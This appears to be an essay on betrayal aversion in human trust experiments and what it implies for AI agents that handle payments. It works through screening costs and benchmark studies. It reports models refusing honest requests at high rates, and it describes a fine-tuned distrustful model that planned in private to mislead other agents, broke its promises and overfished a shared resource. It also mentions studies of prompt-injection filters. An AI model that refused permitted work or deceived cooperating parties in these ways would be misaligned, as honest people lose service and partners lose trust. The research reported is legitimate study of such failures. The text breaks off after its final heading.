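Many people deciding whether to trust a stranger with money want better odds than the break-even rule requires. Part of this caution is betrayal aversion, the tendency to demand better odds when a loss would be caused by another person than when the same loss would happen by chance. This tendency may discourage cheating, although it looks like a mistake because the money is gone either way. If it does discourage cheating, an agent without it could invite more cheating.

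### The lowest acceptable odds

In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) offered participants in Boston a choice between a certain $10 and a risky option that paid either $15 or $8. In the trust game, a second person determined the risky option's outcome by choosing either a fair split of $15 each or a split that gave the participant $8 and the second person $22. In a comparison game, the outcome was random, and a passive second person received the same sums. In a third version, the outcome was random and there was no second person.

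Participants stated their minimum acceptable probability, which is the lowest chance of getting $15 at which they would take the risk. They answered without knowing the actual chance, which was about 29 per cent because nine of the 31 people in the second role chose the fair outcome. Anyone whose number was at or below the actual chance took the risk, and everyone else got $10. This rule gives people no reason to exaggerate, because someone who would accept 30 per cent but says 50 would miss a risk worth taking if the actual chance were 40.

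| Who or what decides | Who else receives money | Average threshold | Median threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | That person | 54% | 50% |
| Chance | A passive second person | 32% | 29% |
| Chance | Nobody | 37% | 30% |

Someone who cares only about average money should accept any chance above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. People's thresholds were fairly close to that when chance decided. They were 22 percentage points higher when a person decided than when chance decided and each person's possible payoffs were the same. Bohnet and Zeckhauser interpret this gap as the extra chance of a good outcome that people require when they could be betrayed. Ordinary dislike of risk can't explain the gap, nor can envy or generosity about the other person's payoff, because the risks and payoffs were the same in both cases.

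Under the break-even rule, a threshold of 54 per cent makes sense if the bad outcome feels like getting $4.13 instead of $8, and a threshold of 32 per cent makes sense if it feels like getting $7.65. On average, then, participants acted as if betrayal was about $3.50 worse than bad luck.

A dislike of giving up control, having to judge a stranger's character or depending on someone's kindness could also have raised the threshold. Bohnet and Zeckhauser reply that employers in other experiments pay to punish workers who shirk, which fits resentment of betrayal better than these alternatives. But that evidence shows how people react after a betrayal, while the threshold measures what they demand beforehand.

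Another problem is that participants had some idea of how often strangers behave decently, but no idea what chance the experimenters had set for the lottery. If they expected most people to be fair, a 40 per cent chance of fairness might have felt like a loss. *What you don't know won't hurt you*, a 2012 paper by Jason Aimone and Daniel Houser, names loss aversion as a possible contributor to the earlier results. The most common answer in the trust game was 75 per cent, which may have been some participants' idea of how many people ought to be fair.

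### Smaller effects in later studies

Bohnet, Greig and colleagues repeated the comparison in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and participants again generally set higher thresholds when a person decided the outcome. These experiments compared groups, so they couldn't show which individuals were betrayal averse.

In *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, Aimone, Ball and King-Casas (2015) had each of 56 students play both games. The students first chose what they would do in the second role. Then, for each of 19 possible shares of fair players, they said whether they would trust, and they did the same for a lottery. They knew that their own group's choices set the odds in both games, so they should have expected the same odds in each.

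| Group | Share of students | Threshold, person decides | Threshold, chance decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betrayal averse | 44.6% | 65.4% | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 23.2% | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| The reverse | 32.1% | 42.8% | 63.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 53.5% | 49.4% |

The average premium was only 4.1 points, because nearly a third of the students preferred to rely on a person. The split of 25 students to 18 is weak evidence that people lean towards betrayal aversion, since a split at least that uneven would occur about 36 per cent of the time if both directions were equally likely. The individual differences are probably not just noise, though, because in a follow-up with 71 people, those with a high premium when the game involved gains also tended to have one when it involved losses. Betrayal aversion was unrelated to how much risk the students took in a separate gambling task.

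Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2017) found even less betrayal aversion in a Swedish experiment. *The (Null) Effect of Affective Touch on Betrayal Aversion* used a similar task to test whether gently brushing people's arms makes them more trusting. Without the brushing, 35 per cent of participants were betrayal averse, 43 per cent neutral and 22 per cent betrayal seeking. The average premium was 1.7 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Koppel and colleagues suggest that betrayal felt less personal because participants sat alone and played against strangers who had made their choices earlier. If they are right, the aversion may also be weaker in online dealings with strangers.

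A brain-imaging study described by Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi measured actual choices instead of thresholds. Participants trusted other people 49 per cent of the time and a computer that chose at random 63 per cent of the time, though the difference came mainly from the men. Generosity can't explain the gap, because another person still received the second player's money in the computer trials.

### When someone asks directly

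Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, found the opposite. Each participant could keep $5 or hand it to a stranger, who then received $20 and either returned $10 or kept everything. The participants also chose whether to bet $5 on a lottery that paid $10 or nothing. The researchers told one group that the chance of getting $10 was 46 per cent in both games, and the other group that it was 80 per cent.

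| Chance of getting $10 | Took the lottery | Trusted the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 28.6% | 54.3% |
| 80% | 77.5% | 70.0% |

With a 46 per cent chance of success, the risky option returns $4.60 on average, less than the $5 a participant could keep. At those odds, 31.4 per cent of participants refused the lottery but trusted the stranger, while 5.7 per cent did the reverse. The difference at 80 per cent was small enough to be due to chance.

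Fetchenhauer and Dunning think both findings are real and the two methods measure different things. A minimum acceptable probability is a condition people set before committing to anyone. When people are asked directly, they face a particular person, and refusing would show that they distrust that person. In another of their studies, over 60 per cent of participants handed over the money when they had already been assigned a partner, but only about 35 per cent did when they would be assigned one only if they handed it over.

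Generosity is a simpler explanation, but a further study that Fetchenhauer and Dunning cite counts against it. A stranger whom nobody trusted got nothing in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's game but $10 in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's, so generous people had more reason to trust in the first game. In the further study, 57 per cent of participants trusted a stranger, but only 28 per cent accepted a coin flip that gave another person the same payoffs. If people had mainly wanted to give a stranger money, more of them should have accepted the coin flip.

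Fetchenhauer, Ehlebracht and colleagues (2019), in *The Relationship between Interpersonal Trust and Non-Social Risky Decisions*, tested for betrayal aversion again with various payoffs and found no sign that it guided decisions. They had 839 participants, far more than the original experiment, so the effect can't be as general as the first results suggested. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, argue that social norms explain much of the trust people show in such games.

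People may lose their caution when a con artist makes a direct request, which is when they need it. A company can set its agent's threshold in advance, as Bohnet and Zeckhauser's participants did. But the agent applies that threshold while a counterpart is asking it for money, and a model that has learned human politeness may be less likely to refuse.

### Not wanting to know

*Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* (Aimone and Houser, 2011) used a game in which an investor decides whether to trust a trustee. If the investor doesn't, they each get $5. If the investor does, the trustee can either split $30 evenly or keep $28 and leave the investor $2.

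In the ordinary version, 65.4 per cent of investors trusted. In a second version, investors who trusted were paid according to a random draw from all the trustees' decisions. The odds were the same, but an investor who got $2 knew only that some trustee had been greedy, not whether it was their own. Trust rose to 92.0 per cent. In a third version, investors could choose between the draw and their own trustee's decision. Everyone trusted one way or the other, and Aimone and colleagues report that 46.2 per cent chose the draw.

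These investors seem to have been avoiding the knowledge that a particular person had betrayed them. Financial risk doesn't explain their behavior, because the draw had the same average payoff. Their behavior is better evidence for betrayal aversion than the thresholds are, because it doesn't depend on people stating a probability.

Across the three versions, 66.3 per cent of trustees kept the $28. Trusting was still more profitable on average, because an investor needs only a 23 per cent chance of an even split to break even. Trusting returned an average of $6.38, compared with $5 for refusing, so investors who refused in the ordinary version gave up an average of $1.38 each.

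### How the aversion could deter cheating

So far betrayal aversion only seems to cost money. Aimone and Houser argue that it also makes trustees more honest, in five steps:

1. Investors suffer when they learn that a particular person has betrayed them, on top of losing the money.
2. Trustees expect this, since many of them would feel the same.
3. Some trustees dislike causing that suffering, so keeping the money is less attractive to them.
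4. Some of them therefore share money that they would otherwise have kept.
5. Trusting becomes more profitable, even for investors who don't mind betrayal.

If the argument is right, trustees should behave worse when they know the investor will never find out. In the earlier version, only the investors knew about the random draw. Aimone and Houser ran it again with everyone in the same room, and both sides read both sets of instructions. The share of trustees who kept the $28 rose from 66.3 to 85.3 per cent. The average return on trusting fell to $3.91, less than the safe $5, and only 58.8 per cent of investors trusted.

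At these rates, investors averaged about $5.90 in the ordinary game and $4.36 in the new one. But the aversion's benefits are uneven. An investor who refuses to trust gets $5, while one who always trusts gets $6.38, partly because trustees are wary of hurting the others.

In the new version, trustees also knew that their decision would set the payment of a randomly chosen investor, not of the one who had trusted them. This may have made them feel less responsible for that person, whether or not they cared about hurt feelings.

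Li and Cox avoided this problem in *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?* In their game, an investor could take a safe $10 or trust a trustee to divide a sum of money, which a coin flip made small or large. An investor who got $15 might have had a trustee who divided a small sum fairly or one who divided a large sum greedily. When investors never learned the result of the coin flip, 80.6 per cent of trustees were greedy with the large sum, compared with 65.7 per cent when investors learned it afterwards. Greed with the small sum was always visible, and its rate did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

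This supports the deterrence argument only weakly. If hiding the betrayal made no difference, a gap that large in the predicted direction would still occur about 8 per cent of the time. The greedy choice with the large sum also left the investor $5 better off than if they had refused to trust, so it wasn't exploitation in the strict sense. Trustees may be more or less reluctant to make a greedy choice when the investor actually loses money.

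### What an artificial agent could borrow

All the trustees in these experiments were people, so applying the results to AI agents is an inference. Human betrayal aversion combines a higher threshold for trusting, a visible readiness to refuse and an emotion, and an AI agent could have one of these without the others.

A higher threshold is the easiest to copy because it is only a number. Some language models already send more to a random device than to a person. But a threshold can only screen out odds that the agent knows are bad. If a con artist convinces the vending company's agent that he works for its old wholesaler, the agent may put the chance that he is honest at 95 per cent, which is above a threshold of either 32 or 54 per cent.

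A higher threshold also means rejecting good deals. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game, a 40 per cent chance of a fair partner makes the risky option worth $10.80 on average, but someone who insists on 54 per cent takes the guaranteed $10. A company might still want a safety margin because its agent's estimates are unreliable or because dishonest sellers seek the agent out. But these are reasons to adjust the estimated odds, and they apply to any source of error, not just betrayal.

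Readiness to refuse is more promising, because it gives even a counterpart with no conscience a reason to be honest. Tit-for-tat does this in repeated dealings. In a one-off deal, the counterpart has to know beforehand what the agent will refuse and believe that it will. After Anthropic's shopkeeping agent went back on its promise to abolish discount codes, customers had little reason to take its next announcement seriously.

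People's aversion to betrayal makes their refusals believable, because someone who hates being cheated may turn down a deal even when accepting would be profitable. Software doesn't need a feeling to do this, since its developers can fix the rule in code. But the aversion also appeals to the counterpart's conscience, which a fixed rule can't do. A wholesaler who would feel bad about cheating a shopkeeper may feel nothing about cheating a program. Aimone and Houser's trustees became greedier when they knew their investor would never learn of a betrayal, and people may act similarly toward an agent they think cannot be hurt. A selling agent trained only for profit may have no conscience to appeal to.

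An agent could express hurt it doesn't have, but that would be a lie and would stop working once people recognised it. The agent could instead remind the seller that a human principal will see the records. That would be honest and might have some of the same effect, though none of these experiments tested it.

Almost half of the investors who had the choice avoided finding out whether their own trustee had cheated them. This habit would be harmful for an AI agent to copy, because an agent that didn't know it had been cheated could not stop dealing with the cheat or warn its principal.

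### A threshold nobody can see

Bohnet and Zeckhauser didn't tell the people in the second role that the first players were setting thresholds, because the second players might have tried to influence the odds. The high thresholds in that experiment therefore only determined who took the risk and couldn't have made anyone more honest.

A simple model with the payoffs from Kreps's trust game shows why this matters. The buyer gets 10 if the wholesaler ships and −5 if it cheats, the wholesaler gets 10 or 15, and both get 0 if there is no deal. The wholesaler ships a share q of the orders that buyers have paid for, and buyers can see its record. The average payoffs per paid order are

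- buyer: 10q − 5(1 − q) = 15q − 5
- wholesaler: 10q + 15(1 − q) = 15 − 5q

The wholesaler wants q as low as possible, but it would rather ship every order than lose the buyer. If the agent announces that it pays only wholesalers that ship at least 80 per cent of orders, the wholesaler does best by shipping exactly 80 per cent. The buyer then averages 7 and the wholesaler 11. If the agent announces the break-even threshold of one third, the wholesaler ships one third of its orders and the buyer averages 0. The buyer therefore profits when the agent announces a threshold well above break-even.

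If the agent keeps its threshold secret, the wholesaler has to guess what buyers generally accept. If it guesses 50 per cent, it ships half its orders. A buyer that uses the break-even threshold pays and averages 2.5 per order. The agent, whose secret threshold is 80 per cent, refuses and gets 0. Its refusal doesn't make the wholesaler more honest, because the wholesaler doesn't know about the higher threshold.

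A secret threshold may become known over time. If thousands of agents run on the same model and all refuse the same wholesalers, those wholesalers lose enough sales to notice. If only one agent is strict, they may lose too few. Wholesalers who notice still have to work out that the problem was their delivery record, not their price, so an agent that gives its reason for refusing helps them learn.

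The buyer also has to be able to see how honest the wholesaler is. If wholesalers can fake their records or start again under new names, announcing a threshold of 80 per cent only lets them know what record to fake. Even with accurate records, the wholesaler in the model cheats on one order in five, because it knows the buyer will tolerate that. Raising the announced threshold to 100 per cent would stop the cheating, but a single lost parcel would then end the trade.

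## What distrust costs

A strict agent loses less to cheats, but it also turns away honest people it mistakes for adversaries. Honest requests usually far outnumber dishonest ones, so even a small error rate can produce many of these false alarms.

Suppose the vending company's agent receives 10,000 requests a year, from customers who want refunds, suppliers who want payment and so on. One per cent of the requests come from cheats. The agent screens every request and blocks 90 per cent of the dishonest ones and 5 per cent of the honest ones.

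| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest requests | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All requests | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The screen catches 90 per cent of attacks, but only 90 of the 585 requests it blocks, about 15 per cent, are attacks, so anyone the agent blocks is probably honest.

The screen may still be worth having, because refusing an honest request can cost the company much less than falling for a con. Suppose each such refusal loses it $20 in business.

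| Loss per successful con | Total cost without screening | Total cost with screening |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 100 × $500 = $50,000 | 10 × $500 + 495 × $20 = $14,900 |
| $50 | 100 × $50 = $5,000 | 10 × $50 + 495 × $20 = $10,400 |

The same screen saves $35,100 in the first case and wastes $5,400 in the second. It prevents 90 cons at a cost of $9,900 in false alarms, so it pays for itself if a con costs more than $110. In general, let a be the share of requests that are attacks, d the share of attacks the screen catches and f the share of honest requests it blocks. If a con costs L and a false alarm costs c, screening pays when

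a × d × L > (1 − a) × f × c.

This holds if more than about one request in 450 is an attack when the cons are for $500, or more than one in 46 when they are for $50.

Even when screening saves money, a stricter screen may raise the total cost. Suppose the company tightens its screen so that it catches 95 per cent of attacks but blocks 10 per cent of honest requests. If each successful attack costs $500, the total cost rises from $14,900 to $22,300, because the screen stops five more attacks but blocks 495 more honest requests.

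### How often agents refuse honest requests

The 5 per cent in the example is invented. Measured rates range from almost zero to 100 per cent, depending on the model and on how closely the honest requests resemble attacks.

*Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models against fraudsters who could send forged images, documents, websites and videos. Claude Opus 5 fell for the fewest attacks, 7.1 per cent, but it also refused 32.1 per cent of 84 legitimate requests, even though checking confirmed that they were genuine. MiniMax-M3 fell for 14.3 per cent of the attacks and refused 51.2 per cent of the legitimate requests.

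With $500 cons, an agent with Opus 5's error rates would cost the vending company about $67,000, more than the $50,000 it would lose by trusting everybody. This comparison overstates Opus 5's cost, because the honest requests in the test were modelled on scams. Most requests to a vending company are more routine, and an agent would presumably refuse fewer of them.

Safety instructions often make models refuse more often, as they did with GPT-5.4 in the Chinese con-artist tests. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), such an instruction raised the refusal rate for harmless but sensitive questions from 2.3 to 13.3 per cent for GPT-5.2, and from 4.7 to 11.7 per cent for the small open model GPT-oss-20b.

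Safety rules can make an agent more cautious without making it better at identifying forgeries. When He and colleagues added such rules to GPT-5.6-Sol in the tests with forged material, attack success on the Chinese tasks fell from 34.8 to 10.8 per cent, but the share of forged items that the model failed to identify rose from 50.4 to 63.5 per cent. The scoring somewhat exaggerates this rise, because an agent that refuses without comment gets no credit for noticing a fake. The model also checked more claims with the rules in place, so it wasn't refusing blindly. Still, an agent that can't say what is wrong with a forged invoice will have trouble knowing when to accept a real one.

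Refusals can also lead to more refusals. In an experiment reported in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers filled an agent's history with examples of refusing and then gave it ordinary tasks. After 20 refusals, Llama-3.1-8B refused 14.8 per cent of the tasks, compared with none when it started fresh. Qwen3-30B-A3B refused only 0.8 per cent. With some models, then, a customer who writes just after a wave of scams may get worse treatment than one who wrote before it.

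Gupta (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tried to make models more likely to refuse by strengthening a pattern in their internal activity associated with refusal. This nearly eliminated unsafe actions, but only at strengths that also suppressed harmless actions or made the output worse.

Narrow rules block much less legitimate work. *SkillShield* (2026) tested security instructions for coding agents on 731 harmless programming tasks with six models. Rules written in advance, which usually named particular dangerous commands, caused refusals in 0.11 to 0.14 per cent of cases on average. Rules distilled from past failures relied on broader signals, and one version averaged 1.49 per cent. But programming is an easy case because harmless tasks rarely contain the dangerous commands, whereas an honest request for payment may look exactly like a dishonest one.

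### Reacting to how a message sounds

In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models react to the facts of a scam or to its tone. They wrote 300 conversations about renting a home, 60 of them honest. Each situation appeared in three versions with the same facts: one with the urgency typical of scams, one neutral and one polished. As the conversation unfolded, the model had to choose whether to continue, verify, warn the user or stop. Any choice except continuing counted as an intervention. A smaller test about job offers included 20 honest conversations.

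| Model | Intervened in housing scams | Intervened in honest housing conversations | Intervened in honest job conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 24.2% | 31.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 20.0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 1.7% | 85% |

Llama intervened in 17.5 per cent of the scams with neutral wording and 32.5 per cent of those with suspicious wording, although the facts were the same. It also intervened more often in honest housing conversations than in scams, so its warnings were useless there.

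Claude Sonnet 4.6 did almost perfectly in the housing test but intervened in 17 of the 20 honest job conversations (85 per cent). If one conversation in 100 is a scam, a housing conversation in which Claude intervenes has about a 37 per cent chance of being one. For a job conversation the chance is only about 1.1 per cent, because Claude intervened almost regardless of whether the offer was honest. Twenty conversations is a small sample, and the 85 per cent isn't a refusal rate, since asking to verify a job offer is often sensible. But a company that had tested only the housing conversations would not have seen how often Claude intervenes in honest job conversations.

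Filters that look for prompt injection have similar problems. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that defences had learned to react to a passage's position, trigger words and certain topics instead of malicious intent. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), the filters often blocked discussions of security that contained no attempt to override instructions. When the researchers required good overall accuracy, every type of filter still blocked well over 10 per cent of the difficult harmless texts that came from outside sources. The best filter's confidence scores were close to certainty even when it was wrong, so a company couldn't fix its mistakes by raising the confidence required to block a text.

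Training on realistic examples can reduce false alarms a lot. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) reports an average false-positive rate of 0.24 for commercial models judging scam calls, compared with 0.02 for small models after specialised training. *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini labelled 351 of 1,426 honest messages as scams, while two specially trained small models mislabelled four each. Training made these small models better at telling scams from honest messages, rather than more suspicious. It is less clear whether they would do as well on an unfamiliar kind of scam, given what happened to Claude when the subject changed from housing to jobs.

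### Who gets refused

Some honest people look more like scammers than others. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports that a scam detector raised five false alarms on 76 honest conversations that resembled scams. The conversations it wrongly flagged included ones with a stranger who kept chatting, a relative who needed money and somebody organising a gift-card purchase.

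Language may also affect how often an agent refuses legitimate requests. In the con-artist tests by He and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 15 of 40 legitimate requests in Chinese but only three of 40 in English. The scenarios also differed, so language may not be the cause.

An average false-alarm rate hides this kind of difference. Suppose the 9,900 honest requests come from 990 customers who make ten each. If the screen blocks 5 per cent of requests at random, about nine customers in ten have at most one refusal a year. If it instead reacts to a lasting trait, such as a foreign address or an unusual writing style, it could refuse the same 50 or so customers every time. Those customers may not be able to go elsewhere, because other companies' agents may run on the same model and make the same mistake.

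The company also has little reason to notice its false alarms. It eventually finds out about a successful con, but in its records an honest supplier it refused looks the same as a cheat it refused. The $20 in the example covers only the company's loss, not the supplier's or the customer's, so a company that looks only at its own accounts will tolerate more false alarms than it would if it had to pay for all the harm.

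### Teaching a model to expect the worst

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested what happens when a model becomes suspicious of people in general. They used a language model to write four sets of about 12,000 documents, including news articles, research papers and forum threads, about how people use AI assistants. The sets described the same tasks but gave users different motives: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate personal goals or simply finishing the task. For example, researchers used AI to make a field's findings accessible in one set, and to hide contrary evidence and mislead funders in another.

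The researchers then trained one version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on the set about helpful users (the trusting version) and another on the set about exploitative users (the distrustful version). Both played the tripled-transfer trust game and saw a record of how the other player had treated earlier senders. In some trials a random device, rather than a person, decided how much to return. The table shows how much of its $10 each version sent after seeing ten past exchanges.

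| Who decides the return | Past returns | Original model | Trusting version | Distrustful version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Generous | $6.2 | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| A person | Exploitative | $3.9 | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| A random device | Generous | $5.1 | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| A random device | Exploitative | $3.6 | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The trusting version sent $4.3 to a person who had exploited ten previous senders. The training explains little of this, because the original model sent almost as much. The trusting version sent nothing after seeing only three exploitative exchanges, and it is unclear why more evidence of bad behaviour made it more generous.

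The distrustful version avoided this mistake, and it still sent $7.3 to a person with a good record. It was more distrustful of users of AI assistants, the group its training documents had described. It sent them $3.0 when they had no record and $3.7 after ten generous exchanges, while the trusting version sent $8.6. Both versions predicted that such a user would return about $15 if sent the full $10, so the distrustful version was turning down a profit it predicted.

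More strangely, it sent $7.2 to a device with an exploitative record and almost nothing to a person with the same record. Betrayal aversion also makes people warier of a person than of chance, but the gap here is far larger. Trusting the device was also costly, since its record was just as bad.

Kumar and colleagues then gave the models 300 tasks, each written in a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version. The distrustful model attributed bad intent to 78 per cent of the harmless requests and 99 per cent of the ambiguous ones. No other model did so for more than 2 per cent of the harmless requests. Five earlier requests from the same user, whether kind or exploitative, made no difference to these judgements on average. An exploitative history could hardly have raised the 99 per cent rate, but a kind one could have lowered it.

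The model treated almost everyone as suspect, but this didn't make it safer. It helped much more with malicious requests, scoring 0.27 on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (direct help), compared with 0.03 for the original model. It helped slightly less with harmless requests, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.87.

This is probably because the training changed the model's own character as well as its opinion of people. The distrustful version scored far higher on tests of manipulative and callous traits, and its average alignment rating fell from 84 to 23 out of 100. The experiment is therefore a poor test of distrust alone, but it does show that trying to make an agent wary by teaching it that people are exploitative may make the agent exploitative too.

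A simulated fishery showed how much damage such an agent can do. Five agents shared a lake with 100 tons of fish, and each was told to maximise its own long-term income. After each month's catch, the remaining stock doubled, up to a limit of 100 tons, so all five agents could each catch ten tons a month indefinitely. Five copies of the original model lasted the full 12 months in all five runs.

When the researchers replaced one of the five agents with the distrustful version, the 15 groups lasted 3.7 months on average, and none lasted 12. The distrustful agent caught an average of 23.3 tons in the first month. In every run it privately planned to mislead the others, and it later broke its own promises 82 per cent of the time. In one run it planned to exceed the agreed limit by an amount small enough to explain away, then told the others that it hadn't meant to.

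Greed reduced even the distrustful agent's own catch. If the other four agents caught similar amounts, the published averages imply that it caught roughly 60 tons before the lake collapsed, compared with about 113 tons for each agent in an undisturbed group.

A single trusting agent did little harm, and 14 of 15 groups that included one lasted the year. But groups made up entirely of trusting agents lasted the year in only six of 15 runs, worse than the original model. The training also caused some formatting errors, which may have contributed to this result.

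Kumar and colleagues repeated much of the work on another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, with mixed results. The distrustful version again sent less to strangers than the trusting version did ($1.1 versus $3.4), although it expected slightly more money back. The distrustful version also sent more to a device with a bad record than to a person with the same record, but only $2 more. The trusting version sent the device even more than the distrustful version did, unlike with Qwen.

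In the fishery, one distrustful OLMo agent again prevented every group from lasting the year. But only seven of 15 groups with one trusting agent lasted, and groups of the original OLMo model lasted in three of five runs, so groups often failed even without a distrustful agent. The finding about harmless requests comes from Qwen alone.

Suspicion may be easy to instil by accident. When documents about exploitative users made up 1 per cent of Qwen's training text, the model endorsed the documents' claims 64 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent after training on ordinary web text. Future models will probably be trained on many news stories about people using AI for fraud.

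### Starting beliefs and evidence

These results mix an agent's initial belief about a stranger with how much the agent changes that belief when it learns more, both of which people often call trust. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, treats them separately. It calculates the new odds that someone is a cheat by multiplying the old odds by how many times more common the new evidence is with cheats than with honest people.

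Suppose one wholesaler asks for payment into an account in somebody else's name, which cheats do 20 times as often as honest firms. Another provides a reference from an established customer, which honest firms do 20 times as often as cheats. The table shows the probability the agent should then assign to each wholesaler being a cheat.

| Starting belief | Uses the evidence? | After the suspicious account | After the good reference |
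|---|---|---|---|
| 1% are cheats | Yes | 17% | 0.05% |
| 50% are cheats | Yes | 95% | 5% |
| 1% are cheats | No | 1% | 1% |
| 50% are cheats | No | 50% | 50% |

An agent that starts out trusting and ignores evidence will keep paying a known cheat, much as the trusting version of Qwen did after ten exploitative exchanges. Making the agent more suspicious of everyone would reduce those losses but also harm honest strangers. Having it judge each counterpart by their record would solve the problem without that harm.

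An agent that starts out suspicious and ignores evidence will keep refusing people who have shown that they are honest, just as the distrustful version kept seeing bad intent in ambiguous requests from users who had been kind in the past. Responding to evidence would help this agent too.

Responding to evidence can't prevent a loss on first contact, because the agent has no evidence yet. It can rely only on its starting belief about how likely a counterpart is to cheat, and in a one-off purchase there may be no second contact. If the agent sets that belief above the actual share of cheats among those who approach it, it will fall for fewer cons but raise more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs in the first example.

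### The argument for trusting by default

Most counterparts are honest, and the business lost by refusing them never shows up in the accounts. An agent that refuses a stranger also learns nothing about them, so it can't correct a mistaken suspicion. Honest counterparts, such as wholesalers with other customers, may not put up with repeated refusals, while cheats have every reason to try again. Suspicion could therefore leave the agent with a larger share of dishonest counterparts. If the sums are small, a company can treat the occasional con as a cost of doing business, as shops do with some shoplifting.

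The weakness of this argument is that it treats the number of attacks as fixed. With $50 cons, trusting everyone was cheaper than screening at 100 attacks a year. Screening becomes cheaper above 220, and an agent known for trusting everyone could easily attract that many. Trusting by default therefore works best where something other than the agent's judgement limits both the size of a loss and the number of attacks.

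### The argument for suspecting by default

An agent can't count on recognising an attack. Models that caught every old phishing email missed many of the emails that Tan and colleagues had adapted to them. Attackers can also fake the evidence that would reassure a careful agent. In one comparison by He and colleagues, adding forged images, documents and websites to a con raised its average success rate from 19.9 to 29.2 per cent, even though the agents checked more of the claims. Money sent to a cheat is usually gone, but an honest person can try again if the agent refuses them.

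But if attacks look just like honest requests, a suspicious agent can't tell them apart either, so it can only refuse more of both. If the vending company's agent refused half of all requests at random, it would prevent 50 cons worth $25,000 in total, but the false alarms would cost $99,000. When one request in 100 is an attack, random refusal saves money only if a con costs more than 99 times as much as a false alarm, which is $1,980 in this example.

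Some requests do exceed that limit. A stranger with access to the company's credit line could leave the company $9,000 in debt. If one in 100 such strangers is dishonest, refusing them all saves money as long as turning away each honest one costs less than about $90. The agent doesn't have to judge whether any of them is lying.

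## Protections that do not rely on suspicion

By the break-even rule, an agent can accept worse odds when a betrayal would cost less. A company can therefore make trust safer, without judging counterparts any better, by limiting how much a cheat can take. In the first version of the vending example, the agent risked the whole $500 and had to be more than 50 per cent sure the wholesaler was honest. If the company pays $100 now and $400 on delivery, a dishonest wholesaler can take only $100, and the threshold drops to 1/6. If a cheat can take nothing, the threshold is zero and the agent can deal with anybody.

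### Four mechanisms in four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues' benchmark, CoopEval, uses four games to measure how well language models cooperate when the rules change in ways like this. One is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, and another is a trust game in which both players move at once. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both get the lower price, but whoever named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2, so each wants to undercut the other until both are at $2. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put one unit into a pot, which grows by half before they share it equally.

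The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each model was instructed to maximise its own points. In the unmodified games, the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in every game except the public goods game, which lowered its score. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everybody defects and 100 if everybody cooperates, GPT-4o averaged −13 and GPT-5.2 averaged 14.

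The researchers then added one of four mechanisms. Repetition keeps the same players together, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. Reputation pairs each player with a new partner every round and shows them that partner's recent record.

Mediation lets players delegate their move to a mediator whose plan is public. A sensible plan for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then earns a payoff of 2 if the other player also delegates, and otherwise the same payoff as defecting. With contracts, players agree beforehand on payments to each other that depend on what each of them does. The models wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves, then voted on which proposal to use.

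| Mechanism | Average score, all six models equally common | Average score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 80 | 100 |

The right-hand column comes from a simulation in which models with higher scores became more common over 1,000 steps. Most of the low-scoring models had disappeared by the end, so the results are too optimistic for the vending company, which has to deal with whoever writes to it.

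Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain complete cooperation between rational players, provided that further rounds are likely enough in the mechanisms that involve them. The large gaps in the table therefore come from how the models used the mechanisms. They used reputation especially badly, cooperating less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. Reputation also worked better when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts. A marketplace where buyers keep meeting new sellers is more like the reputation condition than the repetition condition, which is a reason not to rely on seller ratings alone.

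Contracts gave the best average, but the gains were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56, though Claude's figure is very uncertain. A model can score above 100 only by taking more than an even share, either through contract payments or by defecting against a cooperator. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts. An agent that bargains poorly because it is too accommodating may also fail to notice that a contract is lopsided.

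The experiment also assumed perfect enforcement, with software that had an accurate record of every player's actions and made the agreed payments automatically. It included no model trained to attack the mechanisms, and Tewolde and colleagues leave that test to future research.

### A contract that makes cheating harmless

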